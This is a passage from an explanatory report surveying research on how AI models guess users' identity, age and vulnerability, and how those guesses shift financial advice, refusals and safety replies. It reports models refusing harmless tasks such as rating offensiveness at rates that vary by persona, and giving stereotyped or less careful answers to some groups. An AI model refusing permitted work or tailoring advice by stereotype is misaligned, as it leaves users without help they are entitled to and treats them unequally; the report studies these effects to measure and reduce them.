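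ChatGPT used "economy" and "local" more often in its answers to the Republican persona, and "democracy" and "global" more often in its answers to the Democratic persona. Memory and custom instructions had similar effects. The answers to the user with no stated views were closest, on a measure of textual overlap, to those for the Democratic persona with custom instructions. The researchers take this as a sign that ChatGPT leans left by default.

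The analysis was mostly qualitative and gives no overall effect size, and with eight questions, a few chance differences in wording could look like a pattern. The two memories also weren't a clean counterfactual pair, because the researchers created them through discussions that differed between the personas. They held these longer discussions after repeating the opinions up to ten times without ChatGPT saving anything. Someone who enters their views in a box for things ChatGPT should know about them may want it to use those views, but it's less clear whether they want them to affect an answer about the economy. Similarly, a user who says she is Mexican hasn't necessarily asked for Mexican recipes.

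### Filling in a stranger's finances

People who ask for financial advice seldom describe their finances in full, so the model has to fill in the rest. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, collected 31,734 answers from GPT-4o to the same request on behalf of fictional Indians. The prompts varied details such as gender, age, education and employment, and some added caste or district, but none gave the person's wealth. GPT-4o had to give advice and estimate each person's wealth, income and savings before and after following it.

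In the 1,404 prompts without caste or district, GPT-4o estimated the men's starting resources at 264,700 rupees on average and the women's at 165,400, a gap of 60 percent. But a minority of very high estimates, especially for older people, pulled up these averages. The medians were 27,000 rupees for men and 25,000 for women, a gap of only 8 percent. GPT-4o projected that after its advice, the gap between the averages would shrink to 47 percent but the gap between the medians would grow to 20 percent. The typical woman would therefore end up further behind the typical man, though no real person's money was involved.

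Caste had a separate effect. After the advice, GPT-4o estimated that members of the Scheduled Castes, groups that other Hindus once treated as untouchable, would have 114,000 rupees less on average than people in the General category, which covers castes outside India's main affirmative-action groups. When the prompt gave no caste, the estimates resembled those for the General category, so the model defaulted to a more privileged user, as with race in the American recommendations.

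When the prompts named one of 777 districts, the average gender gap in starting resources fell to 2.5 percent. Mahajan suggests that GPT-4o relied less on gender when the prompt included where people lived. However, according to the study's tables, these prompts described only young adults, and in the other prompts the gender gap was largest at age 70. Age could therefore explain much of the drop.

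Evidence that the advice itself differed is mixed. Keyword counts for topics such as investment and insurance showed little difference between men and women. When another model compared the answers in pairs, its judgements showed that GPT-4o more often steered men towards investing and starting businesses, and women towards saving, self-help groups and basic financial literacy. Human reviewers agreed with 97 percent of a sample of 200 judgements. SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026) quotes a pair of answers that advised a man to start paying into a mutual fund and a woman to consider a bank deposit or a post office savings scheme. The woman's option is safer, but it would probably earn less over several decades. If many women followed such advice, they would end up with less money than men, matching GPT-4o's initial assumption.

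More information about the user's finances reduces the influence of identity. *Thin Evidence, Thick Priors* (Balasubramanian, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 96,600 prompts that combined 100 financial profiles, 138 personas and seven levels of detail. With eight financial facts in the prompt, the recommended share of stocks differed by an average of 4.8 percentage points between two personas with the same finances. With no facts, the difference was 10.3 points, and the model justified its advice by citing incomes, debts and savings that the prompt did not mention. Stating only how much risk the investor would accept reduced the effect of identity about as much as two to seven other facts did. An assistant that asked about risk before giving advice might therefore avoid much of this stereotyping.

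Gender made a small difference in that experiment, but the difference persisted even when the prompt included all eight facts. In a larger comparison of 33 models, which SmarterArticles also describes, Richard Foltyn and Jonna Olsson found an average gap of 1.8 percentage points between the shares of stocks recommended to men and women.

Real men and women also write different prompts, and this may matter more than a label. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) used prompts from 1,000 American adults, who described their own finances and asked for advice in their own words, mostly from GPT-5.2. To separate the effect of a gender label from that of the text, the researchers set aside the prompts that mentioned gender and randomly added a male or female label to the rest. Most of the gender gap in recommended diversified investments came from the text. Much of that difference may be legitimate, if women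 described different circumstances or asked for less risk. But the model could also be responding to signs of gender in the writer's style and choice of topics.

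## Guesses about intent, age and vulnerability

A nurse checking a prescription, a parent whose toddler has just opened a packet of pills, and a person thinking of suicide might all ask a chatbot, in the same words, how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. The safest answer depends on who is asking, though a salary figure shouldn't.

Refusing everyone would fail the parent, who needs help immediately. One answer could serve all three people if it started with the number for poison control and mentioned a crisis line, which would take the nurse a few seconds to read. In other cases, people's needs conflict. Diet advice that helps one person may worsen another's eating disorder, and a romantic role play that suits an adult does not suit a 13-year-old. The system then has to either guess about the individual or give everyone the same answer, which will be wrong for some of them.

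### Why most flags can be wrong

Even fairly accurate guesses about who belongs to a group misjudge many people when the group is rare. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, built a system that predicts from a conversation in Chinese whether the speaker is under 18. They tested it on 1,665 synthetic dialogues, half of them with minors, in which nobody stated their age. The system identified 90.4 percent of the minors, and 93.6 percent of the speakers it flagged were minors, which implies it wrongly flagged about 6.2 percent of the adults. People also find the task hard, as 50 adult readers were right 73 percent of the time on average when they judged 40 of the dialogues, most of them chosen to be difficult.

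Few services have as many minors as adults. If s is the share of minors among users, Bayes' rule gives

P(minor | flagged) = 0.904 × s / (0.904 × s + 0.062 × (1 − s))

The table applies this to 10,000 users.

| Share of minors | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Chance that a flagged user is a minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,520 | 310 | 94% |
| 10% | 904 | 558 | 62% |
| 5% | 452 | 589 | 43% |
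| 1% | 90 | 614 | 13% |

In the last row, the system classifies 94 percent of users correctly, yet seven out of eight people it flags are adults. A system that never flagged anyone would classify about 99 percent correctly but protect no one. People in danger are probably also a small minority of those who ask about painkillers, so the same arithmetic applies to flagging them.

The real false-alarm rate could be lower, because Zhang and colleagues chose adults who resembled minors, such as university students preparing for exams, or higher, because real conversations are messier than synthetic ones. Catching more minors usually means wrongly flagging more adults. A version of the system without the stored examples and timing information caught 92.3 percent of minors but wrongly flagged about 14 percent of adults.

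A high share of false alarms does not by itself make a protective guess unreasonable. If P is the chance that a flagged user is a minor, acting on the flag is worthwhile when

P × harm prevented > (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm

If leaving a minor unprotected is 20 times as bad as restricting an adult, acting is worthwhile whenever P exceeds 1/21, or just under 5 percent. Even the probability in the last row of the table is above that threshold. But the calculation depends on keeping the harm to wrongly flagged adults low. Zhang and colleagues advise against using their system's output alone for high-stakes automated decisions, and recommend human review and a way to appeal in uncertain cases. They also use a separate step to decide whether a request calls for an age guess, so a mention of school isn't enough to trigger one.

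### Refusals that depended on who asked

*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) provided early evidence that safety behaviour varied with the user's identity. The study used GPT-3.5, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT. Each conversation began with a short self-introduction, followed by a request that the model sometimes refused. GPT-3.5 refused requests for conservative political arguments or proposals 76 percent of the time for users introduced as liberal and 44 percent for those introduced as conservative. For liberal requests, it refused conservatives 68 percent of the time and liberals 40 percent. It also refused requests for restricted information more often when the user was introduced as younger, female or Asian American.

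A chatbot may have good reason to be more careful with a 13-year-old, but it has no reason to distrust fans of the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team. GPT-3.5 still refused them 5 to 10 percent more often than it refused Philadelphia Eagles fans, depending on the type of request. The more conservative a team's fans were, the more GPT-3.5's refusals of them tended to resemble its refusals of users who said they were conservative.

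The experiment was likely to find large differences because the researchers kept only requests that GPT-3.5 had refused for some test users and answered for others. Each group also had only five introductions, all written by GPT-3.5. When the researchers compared two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group, refusals of requests for restricted information differed significantly. Some of the apparent effect of gender or ethnicity on those refusals may therefore have come from incidental details in the introductions. The political results are more convincing because they did not vary in this way and the gaps were much larger.

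Later work suggests that the choice of model matters more than the identity in the prompt. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models with 15 personas that differed in gender, race, religion or disability, and counted refusals of harmless tasks, such as rating how offensive a text was. Averaged over the personas, Llama 2 13B refused to rate offensiveness 87 percent of the time, while the much newer Llama 3.2 3B almost never refused. Newer models did not always refuse less, since refusals rose from under 1 percent in the first Gemma models to 13 percent in one Gemma 2 model.

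Refusal rates still varied by persona in the models that refused often. On average, the models refused most when the prompt mentioned a Black person (14.7 percent) or a white person (12.3 percent), and least when it mentioned an able-bodied person (4.2 percent). But the prompts asked how such a person would label a text and did not describe the user. A model that declines to say what "a Black person" would find offensive may be avoiding a stereotype. The high rate for white people also suggests that these models reacted to any mention of race. The study is therefore better evidence of how models respond to sensitive words than of how they treat different users.

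### Eating disorders and the expected patient

Models now often respond to safety concerns by answering more carefully instead of refusing. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safer for Whom?*, using 97 questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders. These people may ask about food or exercise much as anyone else would, and they may not think of themselves as ill. Three open models (Gemma 4, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6) answered each question alone and with each of 16 short bios written like social media profiles. This design follows Poole-Dayan and colleagues' test of accuracy. Each bio gave two of three facts about the user: race, gender, and whether their body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height) was low or high. About 70 percent of the bios also mentioned an eating disorder.

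Claude graded every answer on seven kinds of risk, such as encouraging disordered behaviour or helping someone hide symptoms. Each kind earned 2 points for low risk, 1 for medium and 0 for high:

safety score = points earned / 14

High-risk ratings were about twice as common when the models saw only the question. A bio that mentioned an eating disorder raised the average score by 10 to 14 percentage points. The models refused only 0.04 percent of the time, so nearly all of the difference came from what they advised. This is strong evidence for letting a model use what it knows about a user's vulnerability. But one kind of risk grew, because models given a bio were less likely to challenge narrow ideas about what an eating disorder looks like.

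The models gave some users safer answers than others. Gemma's and GLM's answers to users with a low BMI scored about 15 points higher than their answers to those with a high BMI, and Qwen's scored 25 points higher. Women received safer answers than men, and white users safer answers than Black or Asian users, but these gaps were mostly under five points. Wang and colleagues point out that the pattern fits the stereotype of eating disorders as an illness of thin white women.

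BMI is harder to interpret than race or gender because it is medically relevant. A person who is already very thin is in more obvious physical danger, so some extra caution is justified. But people with a high BMI can have eating disorders too, and every question came from an eating-disorder forum, so the wording often contained signs of risk regardless of the bio. The models seem to have given those signs less weight when the user did not resemble the expected patient. If a heavier user then accepts ordinary diet tips without complaint, nothing in the conversation shows that they needed more care, and the assumption that they were safe appears confirmed.

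Claude's grading adds some uncertainty. A clinician who rated a sample of answers to questions without bios agreed with Claude 74 percent of the time, and Claude underestimated risk more often than it overestimated it. Claude also saw the bios when grading, so it may have judged the same advice differently for different users. If it graded answers to thin users more strictly because it considered them more vulnerable, the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

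### Explaining someone's distress by their identity

A chatbot can recognize danger equally well for everyone and still stereotype the person in danger. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used 654 Reddit posts that expressed suicidal thoughts, 153 that expressed distress without them, and 500 posts about self-harm from a second collection. They gave six models 16 versions of each post, the original and 15 that began with an added sentence such as "I'm Muslim", "I'm White" or "I'm a teacher". They had removed posts that already mentioned such an identity, so nothing in the text connected the distress to the added sentence.

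The rates at which each model recognized suicide risk and offered crisis resources differed by less than two percentage points between marginalized and majority identities. The differences between models were much larger. Phi-4-mini recognized the risk in about half of cases, while Gemini 3.8 Flash recognized it in 96 to 98 percent.

The model's explanation changed with the identity stated in the post. One writer was struggling after surgery and worried about rent. When the post began with "I'm White", the model's reply mentioned "financial worries". When it began with "I'm an immigrant", the same part of the reply mentioned "your immigration status". Another writer felt alone after a close friend died. When that post began with "I'm Black", the reply attributed the loneliness to an expectation that Black people be strong for others.

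Another model judged whether each reply presented the identity as a cause of distress. The table shows the results for two of the six models when given an ordinary instruction to be helpful and empathetic.

| Model and posts | Marginalized identity | Majority identity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, suicidal thoughts | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, self-harm | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, suicidal thoughts | 4.8% | 0.5% |
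| Qwen3.5 9B, self-harm | 8.9% | 0.2% |

The other four models did this much less. Across all six, the average for marginalized identities was 1.9 percent on posts with suicidal thoughts and 5.8 percent on posts about distress without suicidal thoughts. Immigrants fared worst, with Gemini linking their distress to being an immigrant in 14 percent of replies to suicidal posts and 34 percent of replies to self-harm posts. Yet the models pointed immigrants to immigrant-specific support in fewer than 3 percent of replies, compared with 15 to 28 percent for LGBTQ+ writers.

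The way the researchers added the identity may have inflated these numbers. People who open a plea for help with "I'm an immigrant" usually mean that it matters, so a listener could reasonably take it as part of the problem. That explanation may also be true, since discrimination does contribute to distress, but the writer hasn't said so. A person in crisis may be unable to correct a sympathetic reply that gets their life wrong. If they accept the explanation, they may repeat it in later messages, where it will look as if it came from them.

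Goel and colleagues also tried a longer prompt, developed with a clinician, that instructed the model to sort each post into one of three levels of concern, using only what the writer had expressed, such as hopelessness or thoughts of dying. For the highest level, the reply had to be short, acknowledge the distress, direct the writer to emergency help and people they trusted, and avoid counselling. With this prompt, models included crisis resources in 93 to 100 percent of replies. They blamed a marginalized identity in 0.3 percent of replies to suicidal posts and 0.8 percent of replies to self-harm posts, down from 1.9 and 3.6 percent.

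The models also engaged less with identity in general under this prompt, which could be a loss for someone who wanted to talk about it. Part of the improvement may come from shorter replies that leave no room for explanations. Even so, the prompt shows that a model can guess how much danger someone is in, which safety requires, without guessing why people of their background might suffer.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

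ChatGPT also guesses whether an account belongs to someone under 18, and it tells users about this guess. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) announced the system, which uses the age of the account, the times of day when someone is active, their usage over time and their stated age. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics that people discuss. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave, and it can change later, so an account that has had the adult version for months may lose it.

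Since August, OpenAI has placed flagged accounts in a separate version of ChatGPT, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This version follows separate written rules for users under 18 and reduces graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. When a user asks for a quick homework answer, it may steer them towards step-by-step study. Parents who have linked their account can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

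OpenAI's announcements and help page give no error rates for its age-prediction system. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. With about 100 million users under 18 a week, that would be about 12 million minors. Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* says outsiders don't know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age.

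Errors in the other direction are even harder to count. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults, including paying subscribers, who got the teenage restrictions. These complaints show that the error happens, but not how often. If ChatGPT had nine adult users for every minor and wrongly flagged adults at the same rate as Zhang and colleagues' system, it would restrict about 56 million adults.

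Young children often talk to AI instead of typing, but guessing age from speech may be no easier. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested three audio models on recordings of children under 13. The models classed the children as over 13 in 2.5 to 42.5 percent of responses, and sometimes classed the same recording as both under 13 and over 18. During the study, the provider replaced one model with a successor that refused nearly all questions about age, so a safety claim about the first model would no longer have applied to the product.

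When ChatGPT moves an adult to the teenage version, they get an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI says that it never receives the selfie or ID and that Persona deletes them within seven days. TechRadar quotes a user who would rather cancel their subscription than send a selfie. In its January announcement, OpenAI promised that wrongly flagged users would always have a quick way to restore full access, but its help page now says that whether verification is available varies by account.

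The appeal matters for lock-in as well as fairness. An adult placed in the teenage version can no longer use ChatGPT for some adult purposes, so their later activity may look more like a teenager's, and topics are one of the signals used to predict age. If OpenAI also counted adults who don't appeal as minors when it refined the system, it would treat its wrong guesses about them as correct. Nobody has shown that either happens. Verification would prevent both, because it replaces the guess with outside evidence and OpenAI then stops predicting the account's age.

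### The case for protective guesses

A service that refuses to guess ages must rely on what users say, so it treats a child who enters an adult's birth date as an adult. OpenAI cites differences between teenagers and adults in impulse control, judgement of risk and susceptibility to peers, which are reasons to treat a 14-year-old differently whatever date they typed. When OpenAI's system isn't confident about a user's age, it defaults to the more protective version.

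The two kinds of error also differ in who notices them. An adult who can't get a wine recommendation will probably realize why and object. A child whom the system has taken for an adult has little reason to complain, and may have wanted that. Complaints will therefore make a protective system look worse than it is and a lax one look better. For most adults, the harm from being wrongly flagged as a child is limited and reversible, as long as the appeal works.

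These arguments depend on the protection working once the guess is right. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teenage version launched. A tester posing as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent's, talked about harming herself for 15 minutes without triggering an alert. Alerts also failed to arrive in longer conversations, including some that lasted an hour. A more accurate age guess would not have helped, because ChatGPT already had the right age group.

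### Announced and silent guesses

The models in the eating-disorder study also sorted users, but without notifying them. A heavier user who received riskier diet advice would have had no email, no setting to check and no safer answer to compare it with. When a company announces a guess, it can count appeals to roughly estimate how often the guess is wrong. Users can't appeal a guess they don't know about, so its errors can continue until someone runs an experiment.

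A model can reveal a guess within the conversation. The clinician's prompt required models to assess the risk silently, but in the most serious cases the reply had to say that the writer's words were a cause for concern and end by asking whether they were safe. The writer then knows what the model has assumed and can correct it immediately, without a selfie or an ID. Announcing every guess by email would be impractical, because nobody wants a notice each time a chatbot picks a simpler word, and a person in crisis can't wait for an identity check.

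## Whether models hold a guess about the user at all

OpenAI's age-prediction system explicitly guesses users' ages to sort their accounts. An ordinary chatbot answer doesn't show whether the model has guessed anything about the user, and OLMo-2 may have given its lower salary figures without guessing anything about the writer. Researchers have found signs of such guesses in models' activations when they planted stereotypes in conversations, but much weaker signs in real conversations, even where the answers changed.

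### A dashboard for the model's guess

In 2023 the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT, in Portuguese, what to wear to a formal work event. It suggested a suit and addressed her as a man. When she proposed a dress, it agreed and began addressing her as a woman. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) describes how this led Viégas and her colleague Martin Wattenberg to ask whether ChatGPT had an internal model of gender. The exchange alone can't answer that, because many Portuguese adjectives and participles have to be masculine or feminine. ChatGPT may have used masculine forms because they are more common in its training text, and feminine ones because they are more common near the word for "dress".

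Chen, Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues investigated this question in LLaMA-2 Chat 13B, an open model from Meta. They had a language model write conversations meant to reflect a user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, then trained linear probes to read these traits from LLaMA-2's activations. The probes were accurate on such conversations, which the team took as evidence that LLaMA-2 has a user model.

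The team then built TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows the probes' readings beside the chat and updates them during the conversation. Mentioning a transistor radio might move the age reading to "older adult", according to Weaver. The user can also set a trait by hand, which steers the model's activations and changes its answers. This shows that deliberately changing the activations can influence an answer, though the model may rely on them much less when nobody intervenes.

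Nineteen students tried the dashboard. They liked seeing the readings, which helped them find biased behaviour and gave them a greater sense of control. Seven said it made the system more transparent. Some felt uneasy about being profiled at all. One student said that if the user model was always there, they would rather see and adjust it than have it hidden. The study is better evidence about what users want than about what the model represents, because people can find such a display useful even when its readings are partly wrong.

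The training data are the main weakness. A language model asked to portray a woman may give her stereotypically feminine interests, and a probe trained on the result learns to recognize the stereotype. Neplenbroek and colleagues make this criticism. Participants at a Harvard workshop on the dashboard similarly noted that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and proposed studying real conversations.

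### What planted stereotypes do to the activations

Neplenbroek and colleagues separated what users state about themselves from the stereotypes in what they talk about. They built 14,000 conversations from templates, with replies from three small open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). Some simulated users began by stating a trait, such as being 16 years old, while others stated nothing about themselves. In each of the next six rounds, the user asked for advice about a food, drink, hobby or character trait. The items were neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of one group, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men.

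The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions, with an extra class for those that gave no information. The probes therefore could not learn from the training examples that miso soup goes with being Asian. To take a reading, the researchers appended "I think the race of this user is" to the conversation and applied the probe to the activations at that point. They also measured how unexpected each group's name would be as the next word:

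surprisal(group) = −log p(group | conversation + "I think the race of this user is")

The group with the lowest surprisal is the one the model finds likeliest.

When users did not state their race, a probe on Gemma classified them as Asian 7.4 percent of the time after they discussed neutral items and 98.8 percent of the time after six rounds of stereotypically Asian items. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6 percent. Yet when users asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2 percent of its answers. Less direct requests revealed more. For example, when asked for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

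Stating a trait helped, but the model's guess could still shift toward a stereotype. In neutral conversations, Llama's probe still gave the stated trait over 90 percent of the time after six rounds. When the topics were stereotypical of a different gender from the one the user had stated, it gave the wrong gender up to 38.6 percent of the time. Gemma was more easily swayed. For example, when white users discussed another group's stereotypical interests, its probe favoured that group over the one they had stated. In response to indirect questions, 7.8 to 26.3 percent more of Gemma's answers mentioned the stereotyped gender. Because these users stated their identity before bringing up the stereotyped topics, the experiment shows that a statement's influence can weaken. It doesn't test lock-in, where an early guess would survive a later correction.

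The probe readings call for caution, partly because the appended sentence prompts the model to guess. A reading taken there shows that the model can guess the user's traits, but not that it had done so while recommending soup. The probes also gave odd readings in neutral conversations. Those for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" although nothing signalled the user's age, and Gemma's readings of other traits became more random. A rise from 7.4 to 98.8 percent is far too large to be noise of this kind, but part of it could reflect the Asian subject matter of the conversation rather than a guess about the user. In the introductions that trained the probe, the user was the only Asian thing mentioned, so the training gave it no examples for telling the two apart.

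The researchers also used the probes to steer the models. Steering towards the trait a user had stated restored it, and that group then had the lowest surprisal in more than 77 percent of conversations. Steering towards "no information" failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The probe had learned the "no information" class from greetings such as "Hello, I want to ask you some questions", so the direction may represent a bland opening rather than the absence of a guess.

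*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* avoids the problem with the appended sentence by measuring activations while the model answers an ordinary request for five films. For each pair of dialogues, one with cues and one without, it computes

signal = size of (activations with cues − activations without cues) / size of activations for the request alone

Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models in the study, while cues associated with white users changed none. This fits Kantharuban and colleagues' finding that models treat people who don't mention their race much like white users. Where recommendations changed, a larger signal in the activations usually went with a larger change, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing that signal could suppress the change, which is evidence that the signal helps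 cause it. When a dialogue contained cues to two traits, the change was 28 to 38 percent smaller than the sum of the changes each trait's cues produced alone.

The signal affects the answer, but it may not be about the user. The researchers measured it in layers chosen for carrying the cues' effect on the answer. A dialogue that mentions a Kwanzaa celebration could lead to films about Black families because the model represents the user as Black, or because it represents Black culture as a subject of the conversation. Either way, the signal would be large and removing it would have the same effect.

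Even a model that recognizes a user's group may give a biased answer for some other reason. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) tested Gemma 2 models on tasks about occupations, and its results suggest that the mechanisms behind demographic bias can be separated from those that recognize a group.

### What real conversations do to advice

Kearney and colleagues studied the cues people reveal in conversation rather than planted ones. They used PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 conversations in which 1,396 people talked to 21 language models and reported their own demographics. They placed each conversation before questions about medical care, legal rights, government benefits, politics and salaries, and compared the answers of Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B across groups. In some of these areas, the answers to over half the questions differed significantly between groups, though the largest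 average salary gap was just over $400.

Both results can be true because a statistically significant difference can be tiny. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers measured the probability of each answer. Suppose the probability of "yes" varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 2,000 independent conversations from each of two groups, an average difference of about 0.6 points would be statistically significant, though the answer a user saw would rarely change. The researchers also picked the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence has the most effect.

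Kearney and colleagues attribute the gaps to hidden inferences about identity, but they didn't check whether the models made such inferences or which features of the conversations mattered. Shared stereotypes also don't easily explain some of their results. The two models tended to favour the same groups on medical and political questions but opposite groups on legal questions, where the correlation was −0.52.

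Tonneau and colleagues compared real conversations with other cues, using 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and legal rights. For every question they computed

shift = answer with the cue − answer without the cue

and then compared the lists of shifts. For Black and white users signalled by the same kind of cue, the shifts had an average correlation of 0.98. For the same group signalled by different kinds of cue, the correlation was 0.66. A typically Black name and a typically white name therefore moved the answers in almost the same way, while a name and a conversation history from the same group moved them less alike. How the prompt signalled identity mattered more than which identity it signalled.

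A correlation of 0.98 alone does not rule out bias. If every Black user received a figure exactly $500 lower, the two lists of shifts would still correlate perfectly. So the researchers also compared average answers, which were mostly close to equal for names and conversation histories.

They also asked the models to name the user's race, with "unknown" as an option. When a label stated that the user was Black, LLaMA-3.1 and GPT-5.2 answered "Black" about 99 percent of the time, and OLMo-2 did so 65 percent of the time. When the only cue was a real conversation with a Black user, all three answered "Black" less than 2 percent of the time. LLaMA-3.1 and OLMo-2 answered "white" for nearly every prompt without a cue, while GPT-5.2 answered "unknown".

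The models rarely made a guess, but when they did, their salary suggestions differed with it. With the question and its reading level held constant, LLaMA-3.1 suggested $427 more when it had guessed that the user was Black than when it had guessed white, and GPT-5.2 suggested $1,239 more. Once the researchers accounted for the guess, the race that the cue was meant to signal made no significant difference to either model's suggestions. Since the models guessed the race in a separate prompt, something else in the text could have produced both the guess and the salary.

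*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* reached a similar conclusion with more tasks. Across 24 combinations of task and trait, explicit statements by the user produced significant group differences in 20, and real conversation histories did so in 9. In seven of those nine, no other cue produced the same differences. On some tasks, histories and explicit statements moved the results for Black and white users in opposite directions. The researchers conclude that models do not connect a conversation history to the identity labels they respond to so strongly. That is a reasonable reading, but the study had only five conversations per group and did not control their topics, so a group difference may reflect what those five people happened to discuss.

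### How topics can produce group gaps

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility directly in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*. They combined PRISM with 26,521 English conversations from the Community Alignment Dataset, and asked Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B for advice after each conversation. Where the average suggested salary differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between any two groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. On yes-or-no questions, such gaps were at most 2.5 questions in 50. Individual conversations made a much larger difference, up to $20,000 for salaries.

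The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did. For the same job and qualifications, the models suggested higher salaries after a conversation about luxury travel and lower ones after a conversation about job hunting or a tight budget. In the Community Alignment Dataset, most participants began from one of 560 set prompts, many of them assigned at random, so differences between the people who chose each topic are unlikely to explain the effect there. A statistical model that included topic, demographics, emotion, politeness and many other features explained 78 percent of the variation in Llama's salary figures, and topics were its strongest predictors.

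Comparing pairs of PRISM users shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The table gives the average difference between the salaries Gemma suggested to the two users in each pair.

| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Two people from the same group who discussed the same topic got figures almost $1,500 apart. Moving to a different group adds $3 or $14 to that gap, and moving to a different topic adds $173 or $184. PRISM sorts conversations into only 22 broad topics, so most of the variation came from details that neither the topic nor the group captures.

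Topics can create a gap between groups even if the model knows nothing about anyone's group. If the answer depends only on the topic, then

gap = sum over topics of (share of group A − share of group B) × average answer after that topic

Suppose a model suggests $90,000 after a conversation about job hunting and $92,000 after any other, whoever is asking. If 20 percent of younger users and 5 percent of older users have been discussing job hunting, the average is $91,600 for younger users and $91,900 for older users, a gap about as large as those in the study. But a 60-year-old who has discussed job hunting gets the same $90,000 as a 25-year-old who has, and a probe for age would find nothing to explain the gap.

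Several patterns in the real data fit this account. Younger PRISM users discussed job hunting more often and received slightly lower salary suggestions. Women and non-binary users more often discussed gender and LGBTQ+ identity, topics that led to more liberal answers on political questions, and they received more liberal answers on average. Topics may also explain why Kearney and colleagues' two models favoured opposite groups on legal questions. In the later study, a conversation about abortion made Qwen's legal advice less favourable to the user and Gemma's more favourable. But the account doesn't fit Kearney and colleagues' finding, from the same conversations and different models, that older users received the lower salary suggestions.

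It is also uncertain how much of the gaps between groups topics explain. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topics to their statistical models, the influence of demographics fell by 14 percent on average. In PRISM, where participants had more freedom to choose what to discuss, it fell by only about 7 percent on average. These figures probably understate the role of topic, because the models without topics still counted many kinds of words that partly reveal it. Still, the results mean that broad topics account for much less of the differences between groups than of the differences between conversations.

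The researchers also told the models to reflect on potential biases from user characteristics and to avoid favouring any group. The average salary gap went from $337 to $339. This small change may mean the models weren't using the user's identity, but such instructions can also fail when a model is using it. On political questions, the same instruction removed nearly all the significant differences.

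### Why the studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from how much the conversations reveal. In the templated experiment, every turn after the introduction pointed to the same group. Real people mix topics, and many topics say little about who they are. As with Andreas's imaginary encyclopedia, each clue multiplies the odds. Suppose a model starts with a 7.4 percent probability that a user is Asian, and each stereotypical item is three times as likely to come from an Asian user as from anyone else. If the items are independent, then after six of them

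odds = (0.074 / 0.926) × 3⁶ ≈ 58

which is a probability of 98 percent. A single remark that is only 1.2 times as likely would raise the probability from 7.4 to just under 9 percent. Twenty such remarks, spread over months of conversations, would raise it to 75 percent. The ratios here are invented, and a model need not compute anything like this, but the example shows how the same way of guessing could give near certainty in one study and almost nothing in another.

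Evidence from longer histories supports this explanation. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B sanitized ChatGPT histories from real people and asked it to predict the writers' demographics. The model scored 0.51 for age bracket, 0.76 for gender and 0.86 for country of residence on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The model's explanations for its predictions repeatedly used stereotyped associations. The participants were mostly young, fluent in English and comfortable with technology, which may have made them easier to classify than the general public.

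A more advanced model did poorly when given one PRISM conversation at a time. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, to choose the user's age group, gender, ethnicity and four other traits from lists. It did better than always naming the most common group only for gender (59 against 50 on a similar 100-point measure) and for whether the user was a native English speaker (70 against 59). They had switched off its step-by-step reasoning, so the test may underestimate what such a model can infer. An ordinary conversation is a weak signal on average, but sometimes a single phrase is enough, such as the "hook turn" from which GPT-4 guessed Melbourne.

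The studies also count different things as a guess. The templated experiment counted an effect if a reading moved towards the stereotyped group, while the tests on real conversations counted a guess as correct only if it matched what the user had reported. If a model took a man for a woman because he discussed clothing design, the first method would record an effect and the second a failure to infer gender. Kimi chose "male", "18–34" and "native speaker" too often, and never chose "55 or older". Those inferences are poor, but they are still guesses, and an older woman could get worse answers because of them.

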